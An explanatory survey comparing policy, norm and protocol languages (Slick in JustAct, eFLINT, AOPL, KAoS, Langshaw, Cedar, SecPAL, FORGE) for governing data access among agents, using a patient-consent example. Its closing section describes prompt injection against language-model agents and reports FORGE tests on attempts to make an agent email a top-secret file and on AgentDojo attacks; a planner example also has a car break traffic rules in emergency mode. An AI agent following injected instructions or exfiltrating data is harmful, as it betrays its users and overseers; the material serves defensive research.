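**A workflow across several organisations.** Bob wants to know how many patients have consented to the processing of their data. He supplies a program that filters the records, and defines tasks to apply it, count the remaining entries and read the result. The hospital doesn't want to run Bob's program on its computers, but it trusts SURF with the records, and SURF accepts the risk of running the program. So SURF applies the filter and the hospital counts the entries. They negotiate this privately, and their statements contain only the resulting authorisations and announcements. Bob also authorises everybody to read everything, which is harmless because he controls no sensitive data.

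Amy's and Bob's workflows can run at the same time once the patient records are available. In one variant of the published code, Amy crashes and her count never finishes. Bob's workflow still finishes because his payloads don't depend on any statement from her.

**Published conditions for authorisation.** The hospital publishes part of its policy so that others can apply it without asking each time. In Esterhuyse's version, the hospital calls itself and SURF highly trusted, and authorises tasks by any worker that either of them calls highly trusted. SURF can then read the records for its own tasks without involving the hospital again. SURF could also give Dan access by calling him highly trusted, but Dan couldn't then give access to anyone else.

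The hospital then adds a statement that makes authorisation depend on patients' consent. This statement names three patients, so the hospital shares it only with SURF, although it can't stop SURF from forwarding it. It seems intended to withhold authorisation if any patient's consent is missing. But the rule that should detect missing consent has a condition that no other rule makes true, so it never applies. As a result, a single claim that some patient consents is enough to meet the consent requirement, and the rules don't check who makes the claim. The scenario ends before anyone relies on this statement, so running the scenario couldn't reveal the mistake.

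The agents agree on two changes. SURF had provided its counting function unconditionally and now wants to authorise each use. The hospital wants to keep control of the records without authorising every use of a harmless total. Under the new agreement, an agent is no longer involved in data that it has declared insensitive, so the hospital can release Amy's total with a single statement.

SURF's change doesn't work in the current version. The new line, `(surf tools) involves surf.`, refers to SURF's task, but the authorisation rule checks for agents involved in the data. The line worked in the thesis, where involvement applied to tasks, and the designers seem to have kept it when they changed the other rules.

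Later, an administrator suspects that data has leaked to Dan and replaces the agreements with an empty list. No new action can then be permitted, because there is no agreement to base it on. The suspicion turns out to be wrong, and the administrator restores the amended agreement. The scenario shows that the agents can suspend the system quickly, but it also gives one person power over agreements that all of them are supposed to accept. Agents can also continue to read data during the suspension by citing earlier actions, because the data store checks only that an agent has taken an action with the right effect.

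### The designers' assessment

Esterhuyse assesses the reproduction against eleven desirable characteristics, of which Brane already had six:

| Characteristic | Already in Brane? | Designers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists can define workflows and read the results | yes | positive |
| Users can provide data and functions for other workflows | yes | positive |
| Each organisation's policies regulate the use of its data | yes | mixed |
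| Checkers control how much of their policies others see | yes | positive |
| Unrelated work doesn't hold agents up | yes | positive |
| Agents can easily reason about their roles | yes | mixed |
| Checkers can share and delegate control through policies | no | positive |
| Policies that users can read and write determine who has power over whom | no | positive |
| Auditors detect violations that the system can't prevent | no | positive |
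| Agents can prove that their actions are permitted | no | positive |
| Agents can easily change policies while the system runs | no | positive |

Results on regulating data were mixed because the hospital couldn't use its policies to control who saw its list of patients. Agents' roles are harder to understand in one respect, since agents have to store many statements and work out how those statements interact. When the hospital publishes its conditions, SURF also has to do reasoning that the hospital used to do. But the software has fewer special concepts built in, because general ones such as messages and agreements replace them.

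These are the designers' own judgements, and they didn't ask hospital staff or other users to try the system. The positive verdict on auditing also assumes that the agreement sets the right rules. An auditor can reliably detect actions that break the rules, but wouldn't flag Dan's reading of the records, because it would comply with the rules.

Some of the supposedly new characteristics had already appeared in descriptions of Brane. Alsayed Kassem and colleagues, who include Müller and Esterhuyse, write that Brane's agents can prove to an auditor that they complied with one another's policies. They also describe signed rules for delegating authorisation, such as a rule by which Amy authorises every task whose function Bob has labelled as pseudonymising. They don't explain how they implemented the compliance proofs, so the trial may still have been the first full demonstration.

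The eleven characteristics don't include the ability to withdraw an authorisation. In the 2022 design for Brane, each authorisation had an expiry time, because a patient might withdraw consent. The hospital's authorisations in the trial never expire, so Amy can use them as long as the agreement is in force.

### What the trial left untested

The designers measured only speed. In Esterhuyse's thesis, the scenarios averaged between 0.8 and 2.0 milliseconds over ten runs, including policy evaluation. Agents exchanged messages through shared memory, so these figures exclude network delays.

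The times also don't measure how long an agent would need to find a permitted payload. Amy's script lists in advance the facts she needs from other agents' messages, so she only has to wait for them. The designers didn't analyse how much computation a real search would take.

The trial did not include a serious attack. Dan made one misguided claim and never took an action. A script that systematically left messages out of payloads might have exposed the gap in the agreement. The agents used no real patient data, and no hospital depended on the outcome. Esterhuyse's next steps were to distribute the agents over separate computers and connect them to the real Brane, with its automated planner and workers.

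This doesn't seem to have happened by February 2026, when *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) described the policy software that Brane supported. Brane could check ordinary file permissions, eFLINT policies, and policies for Open Policy Agent, an industry policy engine, but not Slick policies. Kokash and colleagues, who also work at the University of Amsterdam, mention JustAct only as related work. They consider the need for expertise in formal logic a barrier for data stewards and compliance officers, and propose using language models to help them write policies. They have also tested only individual components of their own system, and leave a full evaluation across several institutions to future work.

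## How do norm languages and interaction protocols express such requirements?

Norm languages express such requirements as permissions, prohibitions and duties, all of which agents can break. Interaction protocols specify which agent may take each step and which steps must come before it. If Bob reads Amy's X-rays without her consent, a norm language records a violation, and the description of what happened remains valid. In Slick, an error rule about the same facts makes the whole policy invalid, so the policy can't be used to justify any action.

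### Violation and invalidity

In a Datalog-like language, a rule can treat a breach as an error or as an ordinary fact, and only the rule's conclusion has to differ. The conclusion is either `error` or a fact such as `breach(P, D)`, which other rules could use, for example to impose a fine.

The two treatments serve different purposes. An auditor reconstructing last year's events needs to record violations, which would be impossible if any violation made the description invalid. Bob needs a test of validity to know whether a policy justifies what he is about to do.

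*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) argues that no system can prevent every violation of the law by design. People interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and their meaning can depend on the details of a case. Some duties require a person to do something, which software can't force. Van Binsbergen et al. therefore want violations to be possible and visible, so that penalties or compensation can follow.

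### Facts, acts and duties in eFLINT

An eFLINT specification describes a system that moves from one state to the next. Facts describe the current state, and acts change it by creating or terminating facts. A duty is a fact with a holder, who has to do something, and a claimant, who is entitled to have it done. The specification can also state conditions under which a duty counts as violated.

The consent requirement could be a condition on an act. This version is invented but follows the published syntax, and assumes that the hospital has already declared the types of facts it mentions:

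```
Act read-data Actor reader Related to data
  Holds when reader
  Conditioned by (Forall patient: Holds(consent(patient, reader, data))
                  When concerns(data, patient))
  Creates has-read(reader, data)
```

Every registered reader can perform this act, but has permission only if every patient the data concerns has consented. If Bob performs it without Amy's consent, the interpreter reports a violation but still makes it true that Bob has read data1.

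In eFLINT, an act takes effect even if it wasn't permitted, because the language separates permission from power, the ability to change other people's legal position. For example, an employee who signs a contract against company rules may still have created a debt. This can be dangerous when an act creates consent, because an agent who performs the act without permission commits a violation, but the consent still exists afterwards. A policy author who doesn't want this has to state that the effect occurs only if the act was permitted.

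### How Dan gets rid of his duty

Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen express the consent requirement as a duty instead. Amy is again the administrator, Bob the legal expert, and Dan wants to process Amy's X-rays. Amy defines what a process is and what it means for one to have started. Bob defines consent and gives everyone who processes data a duty towards the person the data concerns. Slightly shortened, his duty is:

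```
Duty get-consent Holder processor Claimant subject Related to process
  Conditioned by Not(Holds(consent(subject, process)))
  Violated when started(process).
```

The duty exists as long as the subject hasn't consented, and starting the process during that time violates it. Dan contributes last and adds three statements, also shortened here:

```
Extend Fact started Derived from started(dans-process).   // he starts
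Extend Duty get-consent Conditioned by processor != "Dan". // no duty
Extend Fact consent Derived from consent("Amy", dans-process).
```

A duty exists only if all its conditions hold, so the second statement is enough to remove Dan's duty. The third alone would also have removed it, because the duty disappears once consent exists. In the original, Dan even grants himself everyone's consent to any processing.

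At this stage, Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen count an eFLINT specification as valid if it contains no violations. Perversely, this makes Dan's contribution valid because he added two dishonest statements. If he had honestly contributed only his first statement, it would have produced a violation and he would have had to withdraw it.

Their extension of eFLINT separates errors from violations. Only errors, broken seals and attempts to replace earlier definitions make a specification invalid. Bob can now protect his rules:

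```
Extend Fact consent Erroneous when agent(contributor) != consenter
  Seal Conditions.
Extend Duty get-consent Seal Conditions.
```

The error clause applies to any consent that someone other than the consenting person contributed, so it catches Dan's third statement. The seal on the duty prevents later contributors from adding conditions to it, so it excludes his second statement. The seal on consent prevents others from adding conditions that would cancel Amy's consent.

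Dan can still contribute his first statement. If he does, the specification remains valid and describes a system in which he has a duty to get Amy's consent and has violated it.

The example leaves him another way out, however. Bob's duty arises for each process that exists, and Bob hasn't sealed the conditions for being a process. Dan could add:

```
Extend Fact process Conditioned by processor != agent("Dan").
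```

Under the 2024 definitions, Dan's process then no longer counts as a process, so no duty arises from it, although it is still true that he has started it. Bob would have to seal `process` as well. More generally, he has to protect every type of fact his duty depends on.

The definition of contributors also needs correcting, because it attaches an author's name to every fact that the author's statements mention. Under a literal reading, Bob's duty would depend on a consent contributed by Bob, so Amy's own consent would not remove it. An implementation would have to accept consent from any contributor when evaluating the duty and use the error clause to handle impostors.

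### eFLINT in practice

The latest version of eFLINT has neither error clauses nor seals, and later declarations can still override earlier ones. van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software restrict what each agent can enter, for example so that agents can't create their own authorisations. This can stop Dan, but the restriction is part of the software, not the rules the agents share.

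eFLINT has come further in practical use than JustAct. Of the eleven systems that van Binsbergen and colleagues list, one is in regular service. It is a Dutch data-exchange platform, released in October 2025, that uses eFLINT rules to check transactions against its governance rules and parts of the GDPR. The specification had 1,543 lines in April 2026. The platform uses a newer interpreter based on the answer-set solver Clingo. In tests with four scenarios of up to 49 statements, this interpreter took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds. The original interpreter took more than 15 seconds on the three scenarios for which van Binsbergen and colleagues report its time.

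Van Binsbergen and colleagues also list some limitations of eFLINT. Legal experts without programming experience find it hard to use, and neither interpreter can report how a fact came to be true. The language has no explicit way to rank conflicting norms. It treats a prohibition as the absence of permission, so an interpreter can't show that one law permits an act and another forbids it.

### Permissions, defaults and preferences in AOPL

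The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008, can rank rules. An AOPL policy applies to an agent that acts in a changing environment. Its strict rules have no exceptions. Its default rules, marked `normally`, give way to any strict rule they conflict with, and a `prefer` statement can put one default above another. The consent requirement, with an invented exception for emergencies, could be:

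```
d1: normally ¬permitted(read(P, D)) if concerns(D, S), ¬consents(S, P, D)
d2: normally permitted(read(P, D)) if doctor(P), emergency(D)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

The sign `¬` means that something is false. If Amy hasn't consented and there is no emergency, only d1 applies, and reading data1 is forbidden. In an emergency, d2 overrides d1 for doctors.

If Amy has consented and there is no emergency, neither rule applies, so reading is neither permitted nor forbidden. AOPL treats this as a separate case. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, call an action strongly compliant if the policy explicitly permits it, and weakly compliant if the policy merely doesn't forbid it. Bob's reading would be only weakly compliant until the hospital added a rule permitting reading with consent.

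To check compliance, software translates the policy and the current state into an answer-set program. An action is forbidden if the prohibition is in every answer set. Without the `prefer` statement, an emergency would produce two answer sets, one that permits the doctor to read data1 and one that forbids it, so the action would fit none of the categories. A policy may also have no answer set, which is a fault in the policy rather than a violation by an agent, and is AOPL's closest counterpart to an invalid policy.

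AOPL can also require actions:

```
obl(delete(P, D)) if has_copy(P, D), concerns(D, S), withdrawn(S, P, D)
```

Once Amy withdraws her consent, Bob has to delete his copy. He is non-compliant at every step where the rule applies and he doesn't delete it.

However, AOPL doesn't record who contributed a rule or supplied a fact. If Dan could edit the policy, he could write a default that permits him to read everything and a `prefer` statement that ranks that default above d1.

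### Planning with penalties

An agent that knows its obligations may still decide to break them. In Glaze and Inclezan's system, a human controller sets the agent's attitude to its policy. Their example is a mining robot that should collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In safe mode, the robot may enter only low-risk areas, and its plan has 14 steps. In normal mode, it may also enter medium-risk areas and needs 12 steps. In risky mode, it ignores the policy and needs only 7.

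The risky mode ranks plans only by their length, so a trivial violation is as acceptable as a serious one. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) therefore adds statements such as `penalty(r6(L), 3)`, which imposes three points each time the agent breaks rule r6 at location L. The planner finds the violations in each possible plan, adds up the points and estimates how long the plan takes. It minimises penalties first and time second, except in emergency mode, where the order is reversed.

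The main test involves a self-driving car in a small town with 14 locations. In one scenario, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points because the car enters a closed road and speeds on every segment. The non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs no penalty points, and the car waits for a stopped school bus.

To protect people, Tummala and Inclezan give rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and exclude every plan that incurs it. In another scenario, the older planner's plan has the car drive through a crossing while pedestrians are on it, whereas the new planner's plan has it stop. But the new plan also has the car approach the crossing at 85 miles per hour where the limit is 25, because the high penalty applies only to failing to stop.

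The penalties are also too coarse to keep speeds down. Driving 20 or more miles per hour over the limit carries a three-point penalty, and all speeds above 55 count as equally fast. On a road with a limit of 45, the planner therefore ranks 65 and 85 equally, and the published emergency plan uses 85. Tummala and Inclezan offer their numbers only as an illustration and would leave the real ones to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

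The effect on computing time was mixed:

| Test | Older planner | New planner | New planner after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 scenarios in a building with locked doors | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.2–0.4 s | not reported |
| 10 traffic scenarios with 6 possible speeds | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| 3 traffic scenarios with 11 possible speeds | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

The new planner is slower in traffic because it compares many combinations of speeds. The improved version saves time by ignoring rules about actions that are physically impossible at that moment.

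Ordinary penalties offer Amy little protection. If reading her X-rays without consent carried a three-point penalty, an agent in emergency mode would do it to save one unit of time. Only a penalty that excludes the plan would work like a prohibition. The approach is more useful for predicting how agents might respond to a policy, which is one of its stated purposes.

### KAoS and the power of administrators

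KAoS, an early-2000s set of policy services for teams of software agents, binds agents to policies without their consent or even their knowledge. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues contrast these policies with norms. In their account, agents adopt norms through their own deliberation, or designers fix them in advance, and incentives and sanctions encourage compliance. KAoS policies can change while the system runs. Wherever possible, the platform blocks forbidden actions in advance, so that even a faulty or malicious agent can't do harm.

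Administrators write the policies with a graphical tool. A policy can permit, forbid or require a type of action, or waive such a requirement. One example forbids members of a group called Arabello-HQ from sending unencrypted messages to outsiders.

When two policies conflict, the software changes the less important one as little as possible. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, determine importance from a number that the administrator assigns and the date of the last update, with newer policies ahead of older ones. Suppose an older policy permits Bob and Dan to read data1 and data2, and a more important one forbids Bob to read data1. Treating each policy as a set of combinations of people and files, the software subtracts the second from the first:

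1. It keeps the people whom the prohibition doesn't mention, with all their files. Dan may read data1 and data2.
2. For the people whom both policies mention, it keeps only the files that the prohibition doesn't cover. Bob may read data2.

The two resulting policies replace the older one, and the software keeps a link to the original in case an administrator later removes the prohibition. KAoS can repair conflicts automatically because somebody has the authority to rank the policies. In Slick, the agents have to resolve such conflicts themselves. Among peers, ranking newer rules above older ones would again favour Dan because he contributed last.

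### Langshaw

Interaction protocols divide authority between roles, such as buyer and seller, before the agents start. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) introduces a protocol language whose actions are communications between agents, such as a quote or an acceptance. Each action supplies values for certain attributes, such as an item and a price. Once an attribute has a value in a transaction, every agent has to use that value.

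A `sayso` line lists the roles that may set an attribute, in order of priority. In the main example, a purchase, the line `Buyer > Seller: item` lets either party name the item, but if both try at the same moment, only the buyer's action succeeds. The seller has priority over the price. If the buyer tries to accept and the seller tries to quote at the same moment, and both actions set item and price, neither succeeds because each party has priority over only one of the attributes.

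Two further constructs deal with conflicts between actions. A `nono` makes two actions mutually exclusive. With a `nogo`, the first action prevents the second from happening afterwards, but the second may happen before it.

The consent requirement could become the following protocol, which is invented but uses only published constructs:

```
DataAccess
who   Patient, Reader
what  ID key, Refuse or Withdraw or Read
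do    Reader:  Request(ID, data)
      Patient: Consent(ID, Request, data)
      Patient: Refuse(ID, Request)
      Patient: Withdraw(ID, Consent)
      Reader:  Read(ID, Consent, data)
sayso Reader: data
nono  Consent Refuse
nogo  Withdraw -/> Read
```

The ID distinguishes one request from another. `Read` includes `Consent` among its attributes, so it can happen only after the patient has consented to that request. Only the patient can perform `Consent`, so Bob cannot supply it himself.

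The `nogo` line also lets Amy withdraw at any time after consenting, and her withdrawal prevents Bob from reading if he hasn't already done so. With the simple error rules discussed earlier, she could not add her withdrawal to a shared policy once it included Bob's reading.

The protocol doesn't cover other parts of the requirement. It doesn't connect the patient's role with the person the data is about, so somebody has to make sure that Amy fills that role. If data1 were also about Eve, the protocol would need another role for her. The protocol also can't stop Bob from opening a file without announcing it.

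### Checking a protocol in advance

Langshaw comes with software that checks, before anyone uses a protocol, whether it is safe and live. A protocol is safe if different agents can never both complete actions that a `nono` declares incompatible. It is live if every transaction that runs until no further action is possible meets the condition in the `what` line.

Singh and colleagues show how omitting one line can make the purchase protocol unsafe. The line stops the buyer from both accepting and rejecting an offer. Without it, the buyer could accept, the seller could instruct the shipper, and the buyer could then reject the goods just as the shipper delivered them. A `nono` forbids the combination of rejection and delivery, but neither the buyer nor the shipper can see the other's action in time. The original protocol prevents this conflict because the shipper can't act until the buyer has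 accepted, and by then the buyer can no longer reject.

In the consent protocol, the only `nono` concerns two actions by the patient, who can avoid the conflict alone. Liveness is easier to get wrong. If `Withdraw` were missing from the `what` line, Amy could consent and then withdraw, leaving Bob unable to read and the request impossible to complete. The check would find this fault, but passing it only shows that the protocol itself doesn't get stuck, and Bob still has to wait if Amy never answers.

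The software searches the possible sequences of actions, skipping any that differ from one already covered only in the order of unrelated actions. For 13 small protocols, the average time to check liveness ranged from 0.2 milliseconds to 0.9 seconds. The purchase protocol took about half a second.

These checks assume that all agents see each action immediately. For use over the internet, Singh and colleagues translate the protocol into one based on messages that may arrive late. In the translated protocol, a lower-priority role can set an attribute only after the role above it has handed over the right to do so. They argue that every run of the translated protocol corresponds to a run of the original. The translated `nogo` depends on what Bob knows when he acts, so he may still read data1 after Amy has sent her withdrawal if it hasn't reached him.

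### Authors, obligations and breaches

The approaches give different answers to who may write rules, whether a rule can require an action, and what happens after a breach:

| Approach | Who writes the rules? | Can a rule require an action? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eFLINT | anyone with access, and later authors can override earlier ones | yes, as a duty | a recorded violation |
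| eFLINT with errors and seals | several contributors, within limits set by earlier ones | yes, as a duty | a recorded violation, while forbidden contributions are invalid |
| AOPL | whoever designs the agent's policy | yes | non-compliance, with penalty points in the extended version |
| KAoS | authorised administrators | yes | the platform blocks the action where it can |
| Langshaw | whoever designs the protocol | no | the protocol doesn't accept the action, provided the conflict is visible in time |
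| Slick in JustAct | any agent | no | the action isn't permitted, and auditors can detect it |

Only the extended eFLINT and Slick are designed for authors who may try to undermine one another's rules. The other approaches rely on a trusted author, so an administrator can rank policies, and a protocol designer can check every sequence of actions because nobody adds a rule halfway through.

Duties are the most important feature that Slick lacks. If Amy withdraws her consent after Bob has copied her X-rays, AOPL can require him to delete the copy, and eFLINT can give him a duty to Amy to do so. A JustAct agreement can make his next action depend on his having deleted the copy, but if he never acts again, none of his policies becomes invalid. A duty doesn't guarantee deletion either, but it gives Amy a recorded violation to point to if somebody notices that Bob still has the copy.

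## How do policy engines express such requirements?

Policy engines express such requirements as conditions on a request. When Bob asks to read data1, the software compares his request with an administrator's rules and allows or denies it. The software looks up Amy's consent as one of the facts, and Amy usually writes no rules herself. JustAct's closest ancestor is trust management, a line of research in which signed statements from several parties together justify a request. Newer engines for agents built on language models still have an administrator but add delegation and memory of past actions.

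### A request in Cedar

Policy engines usually separate deciding from enforcing. In XACML, a policy enforcement point intercepts each request and a policy decision point evaluates it. At the hospital, the file server would be the enforcement point. It sends a description of Bob's request to the decision point, waits for the decision, and then releases or withholds the file accordingly.

In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, an administrator could write the consent requirement as follows (the example is invented):

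```
permit (principal in Group::"researchers",
        action == Action::"read", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
unless { context.consenting.containsAll(resource.subjects) };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and `resource.subjects` is the set of patients whom the file concerns. The file server looks up which patients have consented to this person reading this file, and attaches them to the request as `context.consenting`. If Amy hasn't consented, Bob's request goes as follows:

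1. The file server reports that Bob wants to read data1 and that the set of consenting patients is empty. It also supplies the records that Bob is a researcher and that data1 concerns Amy.
2. The `permit` rule applies, because Bob is a researcher.
3. The `forbid` rule also applies, because the empty set doesn't contain Amy.
4. In Cedar, a single applicable `forbid` rule outweighs every `permit` rule. The answer is deny, and the file server refuses.

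Once Amy has consented, only the `permit` rule applies and Bob gets the file. If no rule applied, Cedar would deny the request.

The policy depends on the accuracy of the hospital's records. If the set of subjects is empty because nobody recorded whom data1 concerns, `containsAll` is true and Bob can read the file. If the `subjects` attribute is missing, the `forbid` rule causes an evaluation error. Cedar skips rules that cause errors, so the `permit` rule would let Bob read the file. Administrators can avoid this error by checking both rules and data against a schema that makes the attribute mandatory.

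The `forbid` rule resembles the hospital's error rule in Slick, but a Slick rule can require Amy's consent in the form `amy says (bob may read data1)`, which only one of Amy's own rules can properly supply. Cedar receives a set of names from the file server, with no record of whether Amy or Dan added hers, so the hospital has to protect its consent table by other means. If Amy wants to add a condition of her own, she has to ask the administrator.

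Central control also has advantages for Amy. The engine evaluates all of the administrator's rules, so Bob can't leave out an inconvenient one. If Amy withdraws her consent, the change takes effect at Bob's next request, because the file server checks the current consent table. An auditor checking an old decision, however, needs to know what the table contained at the time. There is also more reason to trust Cedar's evaluator than Slick's. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cedar's evaluation algorithm is formally verified.

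### Signed statements from several parties

Trust management covers decisions that depend on people the file server has no record of. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) named the problem in *Decentralized Trust Management*. Digital certificates at the time only linked a cryptographic key to a person's name, so each application had to work out what that person was allowed to do. Their system, PolicyMaker, links keys directly to permitted actions.

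A PolicyMaker assertion has a source, one or more keys that the source trusts, and a filter, which is a small program that accepts or rejects descriptions of actions. The application's operator provides some assertions as the local policy, and other parties sign the rest. PolicyMaker grants a request if it finds a chain of assertions from the local policy to the requester's keys in which every filter accepts the action.

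In one example, a company's purchasing department receives an order for $800,000, signed by the directors Jack, Joan and Matt:

1. The department's local policy trusts the company's security office to issue certificates in the company's name.
2. The security office has signed an assertion that any three directors can approve orders of up to $1,000,000.
3. The personnel office has certified the keys of Jack, Joan, Matt and a fourth director.
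4. The three signatures and the amount satisfy the filters, so PolicyMaker approves the order.

Trust in PolicyMaker is monotonic, meaning that adding an assertion can allow more actions but never fewer. A requester therefore gains nothing by withholding a certificate, but an issuer can't cancel a certificate by issuing another. Blaze and colleagues suggest that an issuer could also require approval from the key of a revocation service, which regularly publishes new certificates that work only for keys that haven't been revoked.

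A JustAct agreement could use the same idea to let Amy withdraw her consent. Each week, the agents could replace the agreement with one that names the current week and requires consent for that week. Bob would have to use the new agreement, so Amy could withdraw by not renewing her consent. However, every agent would have to follow the weekly change, and every patient would have to make a new statement each week.

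PolicyMaker's filters can be arbitrary programs, so it runs them with limited resources in case one never stops. Later languages used logical rules instead. Binder, which DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, introduced, treats security statements as parts of logic programs that communicate over a network. *Declarative Reconfigurable Trust Management* (2009) illustrates it with two rules, where `<-` means "if":

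```
access(P, O, read) <- good(P).
access(P, O, read) <- bob says access(P, O, read).
```

Suppose a policy has one rule that lets a person P read an object O if P is good, and a second that lets P read O if Bob has signed a statement that P may. Without the second rule, Bob's statement would have no effect on access. *Certificate Linking and Caching for Logical Trust* (2017) states the general principle for such languages that whoever decides on a request accepts a statement only if their own policy trusts its speaker on that subject.

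### The consent requirement in SecPAL

Microsoft's SecPAL, which Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, presented in 2007, comes close to the way agents delegate in JustAct. The following statements are invented but use its published constructs, with `x`, `d` and `s` as variables:

```
Hospital says data1 concerns Amy
Hospital says x can read d if
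    d concerns s, s permits x to read d
Hospital says s can say0 s permits x to read d
Amy says Amy permits Bob to read data1
```

With the third statement, the hospital accepts anyone's word about what they themselves permit. Together with Amy's statement, this yields `Hospital says Amy permits Bob to read data1`. The hospital's other two statements then yield `Hospital says Bob can read data1`, so the file server can release the file.

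The 0 in `can say0` prevents Amy from passing her power on to someone else. Becker and colleagues show that people can evade such limits in two earlier languages, XrML and Delegation Logic. For example, if Alice lets Charlie name her friends but not delegate this power, Charlie can define a new relation, `is a friend2`, let Doris decide who belongs to it, and state that everyone in it is a friend. This doesn't work in SecPAL, where the limit covers every step in deriving Charlie's statement. Slick has no such limit. If Amy lets the hospital decide whom to trust, the hospital can write a rule to trust whomever Dan trusts, and anyone Dan trusts then meets Amy's condition `hospital says (Person is trusted)`.

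If data1 also concerns Eve, the SecPAL statements above are too lenient, because Amy's permission alone is enough. Requiring everyone's permission takes negation, which SecPAL allows only in the query that the file server asks:

```
may-read(x, d):
    Hospital says x can read d,
    not ∃s (Hospital says d concerns s,
            not(Hospital says s permits x to read d))
```

The sign `∃s` means "there is some s such that". The query succeeds if Bob can read the file and everyone the file concerns has permitted this.

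Keeping `not` out of SecPAL statements avoids the ambiguities that arise when facts depend on their own negation. In Slick, Bob could evade Amy's error rule by writing `amy consents if not amy consents`, but he couldn't write the equivalent in SecPAL. However, only whoever controls the file server can use negation or let a prohibition override a permission. If Amy states that Dan must not read data1, her statement has no effect unless the server's query checks for such statements.

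### What error rules and agreements add

In Slick, the author of any message can include an error rule that vetoes certain actions using that message. For example, if Amy puts her consent in the same message as `error if bob writes data2.`, Bob can't use her consent in any action that also writes to data2. SecPAL also lets Amy exclude Dan, by permitting anyone who isn't Dan, but she can't make her permission depend on the absence of some other fact.

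This works because Amy's rule makes `error` itself true in JustAct. Anyone who uses her message therefore has to accept her veto, even if their own policy doesn't trust her. In Binder, a signed statement from Amy that there is an error would only produce `amy says error`, and the hospital would decide whether to act on it.

Vetoes also give a requester a reason to withhold information. Bob can only weaken his own case by withholding a certificate from PolicyMaker, but in JustAct he may prefer to leave out a message that contains an error rule.

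In JustAct, agreements replace the local policies used in trust management. Under trust management, the hospital and SURF may each have their own policy and reach different decisions about the same certificates. Blaze and colleagues regard this local control as an advantage, and it is one for a server protecting its own files. JustAct agents accept common agreements, so Bob can predict what an auditor at another organisation will conclude.

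Some trust management is non-monotonic, however. *Delegation Logic*, by Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, treats authorisation as the question of whether a set of credentials proves that a request complies with a policy. Their earlier abstract, *A Logic-based Knowledge Representation for Authorization with Delegation*, also covers the negation of authority and conflicts between authorities. *JustAct+* presents trust management mainly as a source of candidate policy languages for the JustAct framework. In the view of JustAct's designers, trust management focuses on deciding a single request, whereas JustAct focuses on how agents' actions relate to their agreements.

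### Are existing engines enough for language-model agents?

An agent built on a language model reads documents, calls software tools and hands tasks to other agents. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Policy engines for such agents make decisions outside the model, so a model that follows injected instructions still can't carry out a forbidden action.

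*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that Cedar and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, are insufficient for this. They decide on requests from a single principal. But a person may delegate a task to a planning agent, which delegates part of it to another agent, which then calls a tool. An engine that is given only the last caller can't check whether everyone in the chain had the authority they passed on. Cedar and Rego also evaluate each request separately, so they don't take into account that an agent about to send an email has just read a confidential file. Tallam adds that they can't evaluate a whole plan in advance, have no built-in way to give a delegate only part of the delegator's authority, and return only allow or deny.

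The argument about delegation and history is partly right, but an application can attach both to a request, as the file server did with the list of consenting patients. Tallam rejects this approach for history because of its effects on correctness and speed. However, any engine that uses history relies on some software to record events correctly. The complaint about allow and deny is too broad, since Rego can return structured data and PolicyMaker could already return restrictions under which an action would be acceptable. SecPAL and its predecessors also had delegation chains long before language-model agents. Tallam proposes keeping existing engines and surrounding them with software that tracks delegation and sessions. The evidence for this design is a prototype of its core, which makes decisions in a few millionths of a second. Tallam leaves testing with live agents to future work.

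JustAct handles delegation well because a payload contains the statements of everyone who passed on authority. Like Cedar, however, it doesn't take history into account, so Bob can still read data1 and data2 in separate actions even if Amy objects to the combination.

### Datalog rules over a history of events

FORGE, the system of Palumbo and colleagues, can prevent this. It records messages, tool calls and their results, along with which events may have influenced which others. Before an agent acts, FORGE evaluates a Datalog policy over this record. The action is blocked if the policy derives `Deny` for it, even if the policy also derives `Allow`. Amy's wish could become these rules, in which small letters are variables:

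```
Seen(e) :- Reads(e, "data1").
Seen(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Seen(f).
Deny(a) :- Reads(a, "data2"), Seen(a).
```

The first two rules mark the reading of data1 and everything that depends on it, directly or through other events. If an agent has received the contents of data1 and then tries to read data2, the last rule blocks that read. Three similar rules would cover the opposite order.

`Deny(a)` resembles `error`, but it blocks one action and leaves the policy intact. The system's operator supplies all the rules and has to finalize them before the agents start. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never happens if the policy derives `Deny` for it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its record accurately describes events and their dependencies. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that opens a network connection by a route FORGE doesn't monitor.

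The tests compared agents with and without FORGE:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make an agent email a top-secret file, 5 per configuration | all succeeded | none succeeded |
| Unauthorised queries to a drug database, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection | 14.1% | 0.9% |
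| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

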